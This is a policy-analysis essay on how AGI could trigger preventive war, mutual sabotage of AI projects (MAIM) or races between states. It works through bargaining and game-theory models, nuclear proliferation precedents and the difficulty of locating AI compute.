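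- δ is how much the future counts. If δ is 0.9, a gain in the next round is worth 90% of the same gain now.

War and peace are easiest to compare by their average value per round. In this average, the present round has weight 1 − δ and all later rounds together have weight δ.

If the declining state fights now, it wins with probability 1 − p and pays the cost, so war is worth 1 − p − c. If it keeps the peace, the best it can hope for is the whole prize in this round. From the next round on, the rising state will offer it no more than it could then get by fighting, which is 1 − p′ − c. Peace is therefore worth at most (1 − δ) + δ(1 − p′ − c). The declining state fights if war is worth more, which simplifies to:

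δ(p′ − p) > (1 − δ)(p + c)

The left side is what the declining state loses by waiting until its rival is stronger. The right side is the most the rising state can concede to it in return for waiting. Even if the declining state receives the whole prize, it gains only p + c more than it would by fighting, and that gain lasts one round.

If δ = 0.9, p = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the right side is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the declining state will tolerate a jump of at most 0.06/0.9, or about 0.067, in the rising state's chance of winning. If that chance is about to rise from 0.5 to 0.9, the declining state fights, because war is worth 0.4 to it and peace at most 0.1.

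If the same rise takes ten steps of 0.04, there is no war. In the first round the rising state must give the declining state 76% of the prize. This share falls by four percentage points a round, to 40% in the tenth, and after that the declining state gets nothing. The declining state ends up as weak as it would have been after the leap, but at every step the rising state can give it a large enough share that it prefers not to fight.

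| Rising state's chance of winning | c | Value of war to the declining state | Best possible value of peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.5 to 0.9 in one round | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | War |
| From 0.5 to 0.54 in one round | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.42 | Peace |
| From 0.1 to 0.5 in one round | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.46 | War |
| From 0.5 to 0.9 in one round | 0.6 | −0.10 | 0.10 | Peace |

Whether the shift leads to war depends on how far power moves in one round, which is the time the two sides need to agree on a new division and carry it out. The calendar year is not in the formula, so a leap of 0.4 leads to war in both 2027 and 2047 if the other numbers are the same. If a round takes a year, a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 in equal steps must be spread over at least six years to avoid war.

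Negotiating more often would not solve the problem. With two rounds a year, power shifts half as far in each round, but the rising state also has only half a year's worth of the prize to hand over, so the largest tolerable jump per round falls from 0.067 to about 0.033. The danger therefore depends on how fast power shifts in real time relative to how much the rising state can give up in the meantime.

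### Why fast shifts are unusual

The balance of power between states seldom shifts this quickly. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the two economies' combined output, a state that starts level with its rival would have to outgrow it by 31% in a single year to raise its chance by 0.067. In 2007, China's economy grew by about 14% and America's by about 2%. Even if the two economies had started the year equal in size, that difference would have changed each side's chance by less than 0.03.

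AGI might be an exception. If it doubled one economy in a year while the other did not grow, the odds would move from 0.5 to 0.67, well past the limit. A new weapon could move them further without any economic growth. But if armed forces need a decade to make use of a leap in AI capability, even a sudden breakthrough would change military power gradually, except perhaps in cyber operations.

The declining state may fight even if it is not sure that a leap is coming. In the example with c = 0.1, it fights if it thinks the chance of a leap to 0.9 in the next round is above about 17%, even if nothing changes when there is no leap. A higher cost of war makes it less willing to fight. With c = 0.3, it fights only if it thinks the chance is above 44%, and with c at 0.4 or more it does not fight even if the leap is certain.

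States could also bargain over the shift in power itself. The rising state might slow its AI programme or share the results, so that its strength grew in steps its rival could tolerate. Both sides would gain by avoiding a war. However, the rival would need to verify that the rising state had slowed down, which is hard with AI. The rising state might also refuse to bargain because it expects its rival to back down.

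### When war is worse than giving in

In the last row of the table, c is 0.6 and war is worth −0.1 to the declining state. It will give in rather than fight, because even conceding the whole prize for ever is worth 0. The inequality no longer applies here, because it assumes that the declining state could always get something by fighting in the next round. In most disputes between nuclear powers, fighting is likewise worse than conceding everything at stake.

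That reassurance depends on what a state loses by conceding. A state that gives up a disputed island still exists afterwards, but one that concedes to a rival with a decisive strategic advantage might not. Suppose its leaders value the state's destruction at −1 per round and expect it to follow any defeat. With even odds, war now is worth 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.6, or −0.6, where the 0.6 is the damage from fighting. If they wait, they get at most the whole prize for one round, worth 0.1. If destruction is then certain, it is worth −0.9, so waiting is worth −0.8 in total. They therefore fight, even though war does as much damage as before.

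In this example, leaders would fight only if they saw more than a 78% chance that the stronger rival would destroy them after they conceded. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that a rival of the United States might doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the Americans are about to get one, or that they would use it to threaten the rival's survival. A government that gave each of these claims an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, would see only a 51% chance of destruction, too low for it to fight. American promises of restraint could therefore help even if the rival didn't fully believe them.

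The damage from war still matters even when survival is at stake. If the prospect of nuclear retaliation raised c from 0.6 to 1, a war now would be worth −1, and waiting would be better even if destruction were certain to follow. A leader in this position has a reason to attack only if the attack can stay limited. According to the RAND study quoted by Import AI, leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they expect to end up at the mercy of enemies set on destroying them and also think that force can prevent this without causing a general war that would bring the same fate.

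AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* describes how Chinese leaders might calculate that a conventional attack, or even a small nuclear one, could disrupt an American superintelligence project without provoking full-scale nuclear retaliation. This would be a gamble, because American presidents have good reason to keep their threshold for such retaliation vague.

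Desperate governments sometimes start wars they are likely to lose. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, gives the example of Japan in 1941. The United States had cut off Japan's oil supply and was building a much larger navy, so Japanese leaders expected their position to get worse every month. They attacked even though the United States had several times their industrial capacity. Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling much the same if they were about to lose the race to AGI decisively.

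### What happened when rivals sought the bomb

Nuclear weapons programmes are the nearest precedent, because a first bomb also promises a sudden jump in power.

The United States had the clearest opportunity for preventive war between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only nuclear power. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, argued that the United States should destroy the capacity of any unfriendly country that began to make atomic weapons. President Truman's government never adopted the idea. It had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and in May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that dropping the planned number on Soviet cities would neither force a surrender nor stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. American intelligence analysts also expected more time. In July 1949 they judged mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the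 Soviet Union tested one the next month.

In the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites. President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out Khrushchev in July 1963 about preventing a Chinese bomb, possibly by force, but Khrushchev was not interested. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. A State Department study had concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

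Israel chose a preventive strike in June 1981, when eight of its aircraft bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Iraq was already fighting Iran and could do little to retaliate, and Israel lost no aircraft. But many historians think the raid drove Saddam Hussein to start a larger, secret programme, which continued until the Gulf War of 1991.

The most recent case is Iran. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and scientists in June 2025, and American bombers joined the attack, using their heaviest conventional bombs. The Pentagon estimated that the strikes had set the programme back by one to two years. International inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again eight months later, they gave the nuclear programme as one of their reasons.

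| Target | Did it have nuclear weapons? | Did anyone attack? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–1949 | No | No | First test in August 1949 |
| China, 1963–1964 | No | No | First test in October 1964 |
| China, 1969 | Yes, a few | No, though Soviet officials hinted at it | The border crisis eased |
| Iraq, 1981 | No | Yes, Israel | A larger secret programme |
| Syria, 2007 | No | Yes, Israel | Syria did not rebuild its reactor |
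| Iran, 2025–2026 | No | Yes, Israel and the United States | A second, longer war |

In every case where a state was attacked, it had no nuclear weapons. No state has started a major war against a nuclear-armed rival to stop it from growing stronger. The closest case was in 1969, when a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. Nuclear-armed states have been attacked for other reasons. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973 to recover lost territory, and Ukraine, already at war with Russia, used smuggled drones to hit Russian bombers at their airfields in 2025.

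These cases fit the model but are a weak test of it, because anyone who chooses p′ and c after the event can make the model fit almost any outcome. States attacked where retaliation looked bearable, as the model predicts when c is low. But China had no nuclear weapons in 1964 either, and to explain why the United States did not attack it, one has to assume that Washington expected a small shift in power.

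The cases also differ from the model because war in the model settles the dispute permanently, whereas Israel's raid on Iraq and the first attack on Iran only delayed those countries' nuclear programmes. If an attack would delay a rival by two years, the attacker has to weigh what it would lose by attacking against the value of those two years, and may then face the same decision again. An attack also gives the victim a reason to hide what it rebuilds. The delay might be even shorter for an AI programme, since the victim could keep copies of its models and run them on surviving chips elsewhere.

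### How likely an AI war is

Burdette and Demelash examine preventive attacks over AGI in the most detail, in a working paper published in May 2025. They leave aside whether AGI is technically possible and ask what would happen politically if rapid progress continued. Four variables shape the risk, as quoted by Import AI:

- What kind of shift in power leaders expect. The odds of an attack are highest if the shift looks large, fast and lasting.
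- How well an attack, or some other way of holding the rival back, would work.
- What it would cost.
- Whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger.

The first and third variables correspond to p′ − p and c in the model. The second allows for attacks that fail or only delay the rival. The fourth concerns the danger of giving in, because a government that expects its rival to keep demanding more gains little from peace. All four have to favour war at the same time, which is a good reason to doubt that war is likely. If AGI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, for instance, a state that is behind can hope to catch up, so the risk falls even if the technology eventually becomes very powerful.

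Burdette and Demelash analyse three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the study, reaches the same conclusions.

The third row of the table of examples explains the finding about monopolies, which may seem odd because the state that is behind has more to fear. In that row, the state with a monopoly would win a war nine times in ten, so its rival has a 0.1 chance of winning. If the rival catches up, that chance rises to 0.5. War now is worth 0.8 to the monopolist, and peace is worth at most 0.46. The rise is the same size as before, but the monopolist would tolerate a rise of only 0.022, about a third of what an evenly matched state would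 accept, because it has much more to lose and good odds of keeping it by fighting now.

This also means that even a temporary lead can cause a preventive war. In the first example, suppose that the rising state's chance goes up to 0.9 for one round and then returns to 0.5. If its rival trusts it not to attack during that round, peace is worth up to 0.42 and a settlement is possible. But the rising state would know that its advantage was about to end, so it would have a strong reason to attack while it could. A rival that expected this would fight before the lead appeared, just as it would if the lead were permanent.

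The American nuclear monopoly counts against the theory, or at least against its more alarming uses. The United States had a temporary lead and expected to lose it, but did not attack. But it had too few bombs to win a war without heavy losses, so its restraint is weak evidence of how a state that could win easily would act. A state with a monopoly on AGI would also have to escape retaliation if it attacked a nuclear-armed rival. James Fearon, in his contribution to Kreps and colleagues, doubts that many leaders would think a first strike worth the risks and losses, even if AGI had made it more likely to succeed. He thinks a war is more likely to come from mutual fear in a crisis.

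If Fearon is also right that states will still be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons after AGI arrives, the shift in power (p′ − p) is small whenever a state's survival is at stake, and a state has no reason to panic when its rival gets AGI first.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons both for and against expecting a preventive war. They see three obstacles to one. First, superintelligence remains theoretical, so policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Second, a cyberattack may do too little damage to work, and a strike on data centres would mean bombing a nuclear power. Third, it is hard to imagine the United States or China starting such a war to stop something that looks harmless.

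The first of these obstacles is the least durable, since discoveries like the one in cryptography give governments concrete evidence of what AI can do. The third may erode for the same reason, because training a model looks harmless only until officials connect it with what the model can do. The difficulty of making an attack work is more lasting, because computers are physically dispersed and nuclear arsenals exist.

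Rendall and colleagues note that states fearing a rival's decisive advantage have started preventive wars before. The United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again, especially if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. They also worry that an AI race would raise tensions over Taiwan and make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

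The Cuban missile crisis is weaker evidence that power shifts lead to preventive war than it seems, because President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the air strike that many of his advisers wanted. He risked nuclear war, but he ended the crisis with a deal that included removing American missiles from Turkey. A government worried about a rival's AI might also take risks short of starting a war, perhaps by blockading Taiwan or threatening data centres. The danger would then come from losing control of the crisis.

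Other writers are more worried than Burdette and Demelash. Patell and Guest place *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high end of published assessments of the risk and RAND's work at the low end. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's 1995 argument and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, mostly because of commitment problems. "Low" and "significant" may describe the same probability, since a 2% chance of war between nuclear powers would be both. No state has ever had to decide whether to start a preventive war over AI, so neither description is based on a measured frequency.

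RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on past power shifts and nuclear proliferation, suggests that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to act especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while they don't know how large or near the danger is. In the model, the outcome depends on c, the losses from war. With c = 0.1, a one-in-five chance of a leap is enough to start a war, but with c = 0.3 it is not. A vague fear that would not justify bombing a nuclear power could therefore be enough for sabotage, which would bring smaller losses and be easier to deny.

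### What the argument needs

Pace matters more to the argument for preventive war than the other three things "timelines" can mean besides a date. The relevant pace is how fast power shifts, and rapid progress on AI tests shifts power quickly only if armed forces or hackers can soon use the improved AI. The argument also applies only if a state's lead over its rival changes. If two rivals improve at the same rate and their chances in a war stay the same, neither gains by fighting early, however capable their AI becomes.

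The level of AI matters because it determines what AI can do in a war. Moderately capable AI might shift the odds in a limited dispute, but only very advanced AI could threaten the survival of a nuclear power by taking away its ability to retaliate. Because p′ is always a forecast, expecting a shift in power can have the same effect as a real one, and a government could start a preventive war over a leap in AI that was never going to happen.

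The risk of preventive war depends on how quickly AGI would change military power, so its arrival date alone is a poor guide. Someone who expects AGI in 2050, and expects it to transform military power within a year, has more reason to fear such a war than someone who expects it in 2027 but thinks armies will need twenty years to integrate it.

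## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

A government that would not bomb a nuclear power over its AI might still sabotage that AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the others through AI before it succeeded. Because every state would know this, none would try.

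The argument has four premises:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate all others, or could lose control of the system and endanger everyone.
2. Its rivals would see this coming and would take serious risks to prevent it.
3. They could find the project and disable it.
4. The leading state would therefore hold back.

Above all, the three want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research without people and each generation of systems builds the next. A lead of a few months might then grow until no one could catch up.

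Rivals would respond in steps, starting with espionage and then secretly interfering with the training of a model. They would then move to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and finally to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The early steps give the other side a chance to back down.

Several measures are meant to make this arrangement more stable. States would tell each other which projects they would attack. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and would avoid protecting them too heavily. Inspections would help distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre used only to answer consumers' questions. States would be leaving their own AI exposed on purpose, but the superpowers accepted a similar exposure in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

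Hendrycks and his co-authors present MAIM as both a description of the world and a proposal. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, support the description by pointing out that spies and military hackers routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology. But these preparations deter nobody unless the other side knows what would trigger an attack, and Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, observe that states do not yet operate by any such understanding. As late as July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* listed the lack of a strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of American AI as a significant gap. It recommends threatening saboteurs with sanctions and other penalties, which is nearly the opposite of accepting mutual vulnerability.

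### The comparison with mutual assured destruction

The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What each side threatens | The other's cities and society | The other's AI project |
| What triggers the threat | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through AI |
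| Can the other side see the trigger? | Usually, within minutes | Only partly, and perhaps too late |
| Can it carry out the threat? | Almost certainly | Perhaps, but the project may recover |
| Do both sides survive? | Probably not as functioning societies | Yes, unless the conflict escalates |

Under MAD a state retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM it attacks to prevent something that has not yet happened. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to get away with a first strike.

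Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made MAD work and find that MAIM clearly lacks four of them: an obvious threshold, a visible trigger, certainty about who attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. They consider the other three doubtful, because a state might be unable to strike back, its sabotage might fail, and it might lose control of its own AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this holds MAIM to the wrong standard. They argue that sabotage does not have to survive a first strike, because it comes first, and that it can discourage a project even if nobody knows who did it. The first point is right, but anonymity is a bigger problem than they allow. A victim that doesn't know who attacked it cannot negotiate an end to the attacks and might hit back at the wrong country. They also compare sabotage to American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear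 weapons.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to show what MAIM is trying to replace. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the gain from success exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the cost of mounting the attack. If I is 1 and D is 100, an attacker with a 90% chance of success needs a gain of about 12 to justify attacking, while one with a 10% chance needs 910. In the paper's model of a race to AGI, D drops out. Waiting does not avert a disaster, because a rival may cause the same one, so fear of disaster does not deter any state from racing. MAIM would restore a reason to wait, because a state that raced could lose its project.

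### Knowing when to attack

The first premise, that superintelligence brings dominance, can be doubted for the same reasons as any decisive strategic advantage: the lead may not be enough, and the rival may still be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. But MAIM can work even if the premise is false, as long as a rival believes it will be dominated. It is harder for that rival to know when the danger has arrived.

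The computers are the easiest part of a project to watch, but they can mislead. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less computing power than its American competitors. Arnold also imagines the opposite mistake, in which China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and Washington thinks it is rushing to build superintelligence. Closer spying might correct such errors, but spies who watch a project can also steal from it, and their target may regard both the watching and the theft as hostile.

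Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand them. But in *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects that a state can only make this threat effectively if it can already tell when its rival has crossed the line, which is what it needs the inspections for. The state could avoid this problem by threatening harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, but that would be blackmail on a scale Abecassis considers unprecedented.

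Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a problem with any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They are right, but a doctrine of attacking on suspicion makes the consequences of a mistake worse. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, fear that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

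The threshold for sabotage is also a problem. Abecassis argues that intelligence recursion is about as late a trigger as a state could choose. If AI went from there to superintelligence in days or weeks, rivals would have no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years, and that a state can deter without an exact threshold. American generals have hinted that they might answer a very destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem reluctant to test the limit.

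The example supports leaving unclear how bad an attack must be to provoke retaliation, but everyone would notice if the American power grid went down. Under MAIM, the two sides might disagree about whether anything had happened. The same hint should also worry a saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and that China could not be sure an attack on AI data centres would fall below that level.

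### Finding the computers and keeping them out of action

Hendrycks and Khoja's evidence is strongest for the third premise. Leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings that give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and only a few factories make the best chips.

Even so, a saboteur would have many targets to find. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI used public sources to locate only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Intelligence agencies presumably know more, and they need to find only the chips that a dangerous project depends on. Rehman and his co-authors still doubt that the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

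Developers might also spread a project across many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that heat and electricity use would not reveal such sites if each fell below the size that monitors look for. Inspectors would have to watch network traffic or visit in person. This is mostly a future problem. Start-ups have trained models on computers spread across continents, but these models have had up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by the standards of leading systems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says large training runs could become much harder to detect within a decade.

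Sabotage may also only delay a rival, since developers can go back to the last good copy of a model. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI, and both carried on more slowly.

During the war with Iran in March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon data centre sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Kahn (2026) reports that the attacks forced them offline and disrupted banking and payments. Haranas's *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026) reports that six months later Amazon said it could not recover data held only in one of its three Emirati zones, and that its Bahrain region was still effectively offline. Customers had to move their work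 to other regions, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). The buildings proved easy to disable for a long time, but much of the computing moved elsewhere. A large training run would be harder to move than a bank's software because it needs a great many closely linked chips.

Sabotage that only delays a rival's AI work could still be enough for the saboteur. If the leading state is six months ahead and sabotage stops its work for six months, that state loses its lead, though perhaps only temporarily.

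### Whether the leading state would back down

The fourth premise holds only if racing looks worse than stopping. Rehman and colleagues doubt that it would, because a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having a rival sabotage it. The programme is gone either way, so the state may as well race.

Suppose, for illustration, that winning the race is worth 100 to a state, stopping is worth nothing, and being sabotaged leaves it 10 worse off than stopping. The state will then race unless sabotage has at least a 91% chance of success.

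| Value of stopping | Extra loss from sabotage | Chance of successful sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 91% |
| 0 | 100 | 50% |
| 30 | 10 | 64% |

In the second row, the saboteur also punishes the rival, perhaps by attacking other targets. Abecassis expects MAIM would need something like this, because sabotaging the AI project alone is too unreliable to outweigh the prospect of world dominance. But threats to punish are usually more likely to escalate than threats to make a project fail.

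In the third row, stopping is worth more because the rival agrees to stop too. This is a more attractive way to make MAIM work, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists the mutual slowdown among its main advantages over a race. It also requires each side to check that the other has stopped.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race, because that state would have to spend heavily on protecting its AI, which would slow it down and confirm its hostile intentions. The second point is weak because a state that only wanted to be safe from attack would protect its data centres in the same way, as in any security dilemma. Mazarr, for example, recommends that the United States hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure to make relations calmer. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*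 (RAND, 2026) also favours resilience over threats.

Better security would also change which kinds of sabotage are possible. If AI companies became nearly immune to hacking and covert interference, only missiles could still stop them, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* calls dangerously unstable. Supporters of MAIM therefore have a reason to want security that foreign governments can get through, although weak security also helps thieves.

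Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. He starts from the 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power. If it did, he sees a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that events unfold as MAIM describes. The same figures imply a chance of about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China causes such a delay and the United States refuses to back down. That outcome is the most likely to lead to war, though the Americans might just carry on in better-protected data centres. All three figures are one person's judgements, and lowering each by ten percentage points would reduce the 25% to 15%.

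### Steady progress with no alarm

MAIM is easier to picture when a state does something dramatic than when it pulls ahead gradually. Suppose the leading state's AI is 1.4 times as capable as its rival's today and 3.2 times as capable in three years, with the ratio growing by about 2.3% a month. A rival that tolerated a ratio of 2.00 last month has little reason to start a fight over 2.05, and it will face the same choice again next month. Strategists call it salami slicing when a state gets what it wants through a series of steps that are each too small to fight over.

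Intelligence recursion does not provide a clear threshold for sabotage. AI might do 60% of the leader's research one year and 80% the next, with people approving the results throughout. The leader could truthfully deny that its research was fully autonomous. Something like this may already be happening at Anthropic. AI has sped up research there, but there was no single day on which a foreign government could have said the company had crossed a line.

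Mazarr responds that gradual progress makes sabotage unnecessary. He expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, unevenly across different fields, so that no single moment lets one state dominate. This gives states less reason to fear sudden defeat. However, a gap that grows slowly can still become very large, and a state that sees this may fear the eventual gap more than any step towards it.

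Hendrycks and Khoja propose that the rival start with minor interference and increase it as the gap widens, showing its limits through its actions. Three years would give both sides time to discuss what each step meant, but would also give the leader time to disperse its computers. The rival would also have to start interfering at a point that looked arbitrary to everyone else.

Abecassis would accept an arbitrary line but draw it much earlier, based on things outsiders can count, such as advanced chip factories or the computing power in one place. Arms control has used such limits before. New START's limit on deployed warheads was arbitrary, but both sides could count the warheads. A major drawback is that this approach would aim to prevent advanced AI from being developed at all, so some of its benefits would be delayed or lost.

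Such a limit would also have to fall as better algorithms let developers do the same work with fewer chips. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that hidden sites become much harder to detect as the size limit falls, because small data centres look like ordinary buildings and there are far more buildings to check. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) therefore asks how quickly a state could build a secret data centre, which would determine how much warning its rivals had.

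### What a slower pace would change

MAIM depends most on the size of one country's lead and on what both countries believe. A commenter defending the scheme beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay argues that the gap between two countries endangers the weaker one, however capable the best AI is. By this reasoning, stealing a rival's model counts as sabotage because it narrows the gap. The level of AI capability matters mainly because it has to be high enough for dominance to seem possible. Both sides also have to believe in the danger and in the threat of sabotage, or the leader will carry on.

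Slower AI progress would make parts of the scheme more workable. Inspectors could keep up, officials could ask what a new data centre was for before attacking it, and a rival would have time to try mild measures first. A given lead in months would also mean a smaller gap in capability, so the rival would have less reason to attack. But slower progress would not create a clear threshold for attacking, and sabotage that delayed the leader by six months would set back its capabilities less.

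None of the four premises specifies when superintelligence will arrive, but the timing affects the third. MAIM was designed for a world in which advanced AI needs enormous, conspicuous data centres. If superintelligence arrives slowly enough that developers first learn to train leading models at small, scattered sites, governments may have plenty of time to negotiate but may lack a reliable way to find the sites they are threatening to destroy.

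## Races between states

A state can try to build better AI before its rival does, instead of attacking or sabotaging the rival's AI. *Against racing to AGI* counts a state as racing if the main aim of its AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rival's developers. One way to tell a race from ordinary competition is to ask what the state would do if its rival gave up. A racing state could spend longer on testing, while a state that wanted AI for its hospitals and factories would carry on much as before.

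A race also needs a finish line, as the Moon was for the space race of the 1960s. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that AI has no finish line, because capabilities keep accumulating and this year's leader can fall behind next year. AGI would be a finish line only if the first state to reach it gained something that latecomers could never get, such as a decisive strategic advantage. If AGI brings only a temporary edge, states will compete for it as they compete for economic growth, a contest no state expects to win permanently.

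The term "arms race" has a narrower meaning than "race". In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre objects to using it for AI, partly because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity and not a weapon. He also applies the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, under which the military spending of two or more comparable rivals must grow abnormally fast because of their rivalry. Military budgets normally grow by 4% to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20% to 25%. A budget growing at 4.5% a year doubles in about 16 years, compared with less than four years at 20%.

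AI fell far short of this test. The Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or 0.7% of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at about 1% and called the rivalry between the United States and China an "adoption competition". Private companies spend far more on AI, but mostly not on weapons.

Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes the situation better than "arms race", but the change of term gives little reason for calm. A security dilemma can leave both sides worse off even if they spend little money. Germany developed poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared French work on the same weapon. Both armies then suffered from gas, and neither gained much by it. Even without an arms race in Wallace's sense, a state could also lose as much ground in AI as China lost in manufacturing between 1790 and 1900.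 China's share of world manufacturing fell from about a third to 6% in that period, while Europe's rose from about a quarter to 62%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land.

### Two games with different advice

Suppose two countries each choose between developing AI carefully and rushing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, use four quantities to work out what each country should do:

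- A is the value of getting AGI first.
- B is the value of getting it second.
- x is the chance that a careful country still comes first against one that rushes. It is below one half.
- c is the harm to both countries if either of them rushes, for instance through an accident or a war.

If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. As an invented example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be one quarter. If the shared harm c is 10, the payoffs are as follows, with the first country's listed first.

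| | Second country is careful | Second country rushes |
|---|---|---|
| First country is careful | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| First country rushes | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by rushing, whatever the other does. It gets 70 instead of 60 if the other holds back, and 50 instead of 30 if the other also rushes. So both rush and get 50 each, when they could have had 60 each by holding back.

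If c is 30 and nothing else changes, the game is different.

| | Second country is careful | Second country rushes |
|---|---|---|
| First country is careful | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| First country rushes | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, the hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, so a hunter who doubts the others will chase a hare instead. Here, each country prefers to be careful if the other is careful (a payoff of 60 rather than 50), and rushes only if it expects the other to rush (30 rather than 10).

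Rushing raises a country's expected winnings by (½ − x)(A − B), which is 20 in both tables. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is larger than c, and in a trust dilemma if it is smaller. So despite its title, the RAND study shows that the AGI race is a prisoner's dilemma only if leaders think the prize for coming first outweighs the shared danger.

The two games require different policies. In a prisoner's dilemma, proof that a rival is being careful doesn't help, because it only makes rushing more profitable. Governments would have to change the payoffs, perhaps by penalising a country that rushes or by sharing the benefits of AGI so that coming second is less bad. In a trust dilemma, reassurance can be enough. The RAND model implies that a country should be careful if it thinks the probability that its rival will be careful is higher than the gain from rushing divided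 by the shared harm, c. In the second table this threshold is 20/30, or 67%. If the shared harm were 200, the threshold would be 10%.

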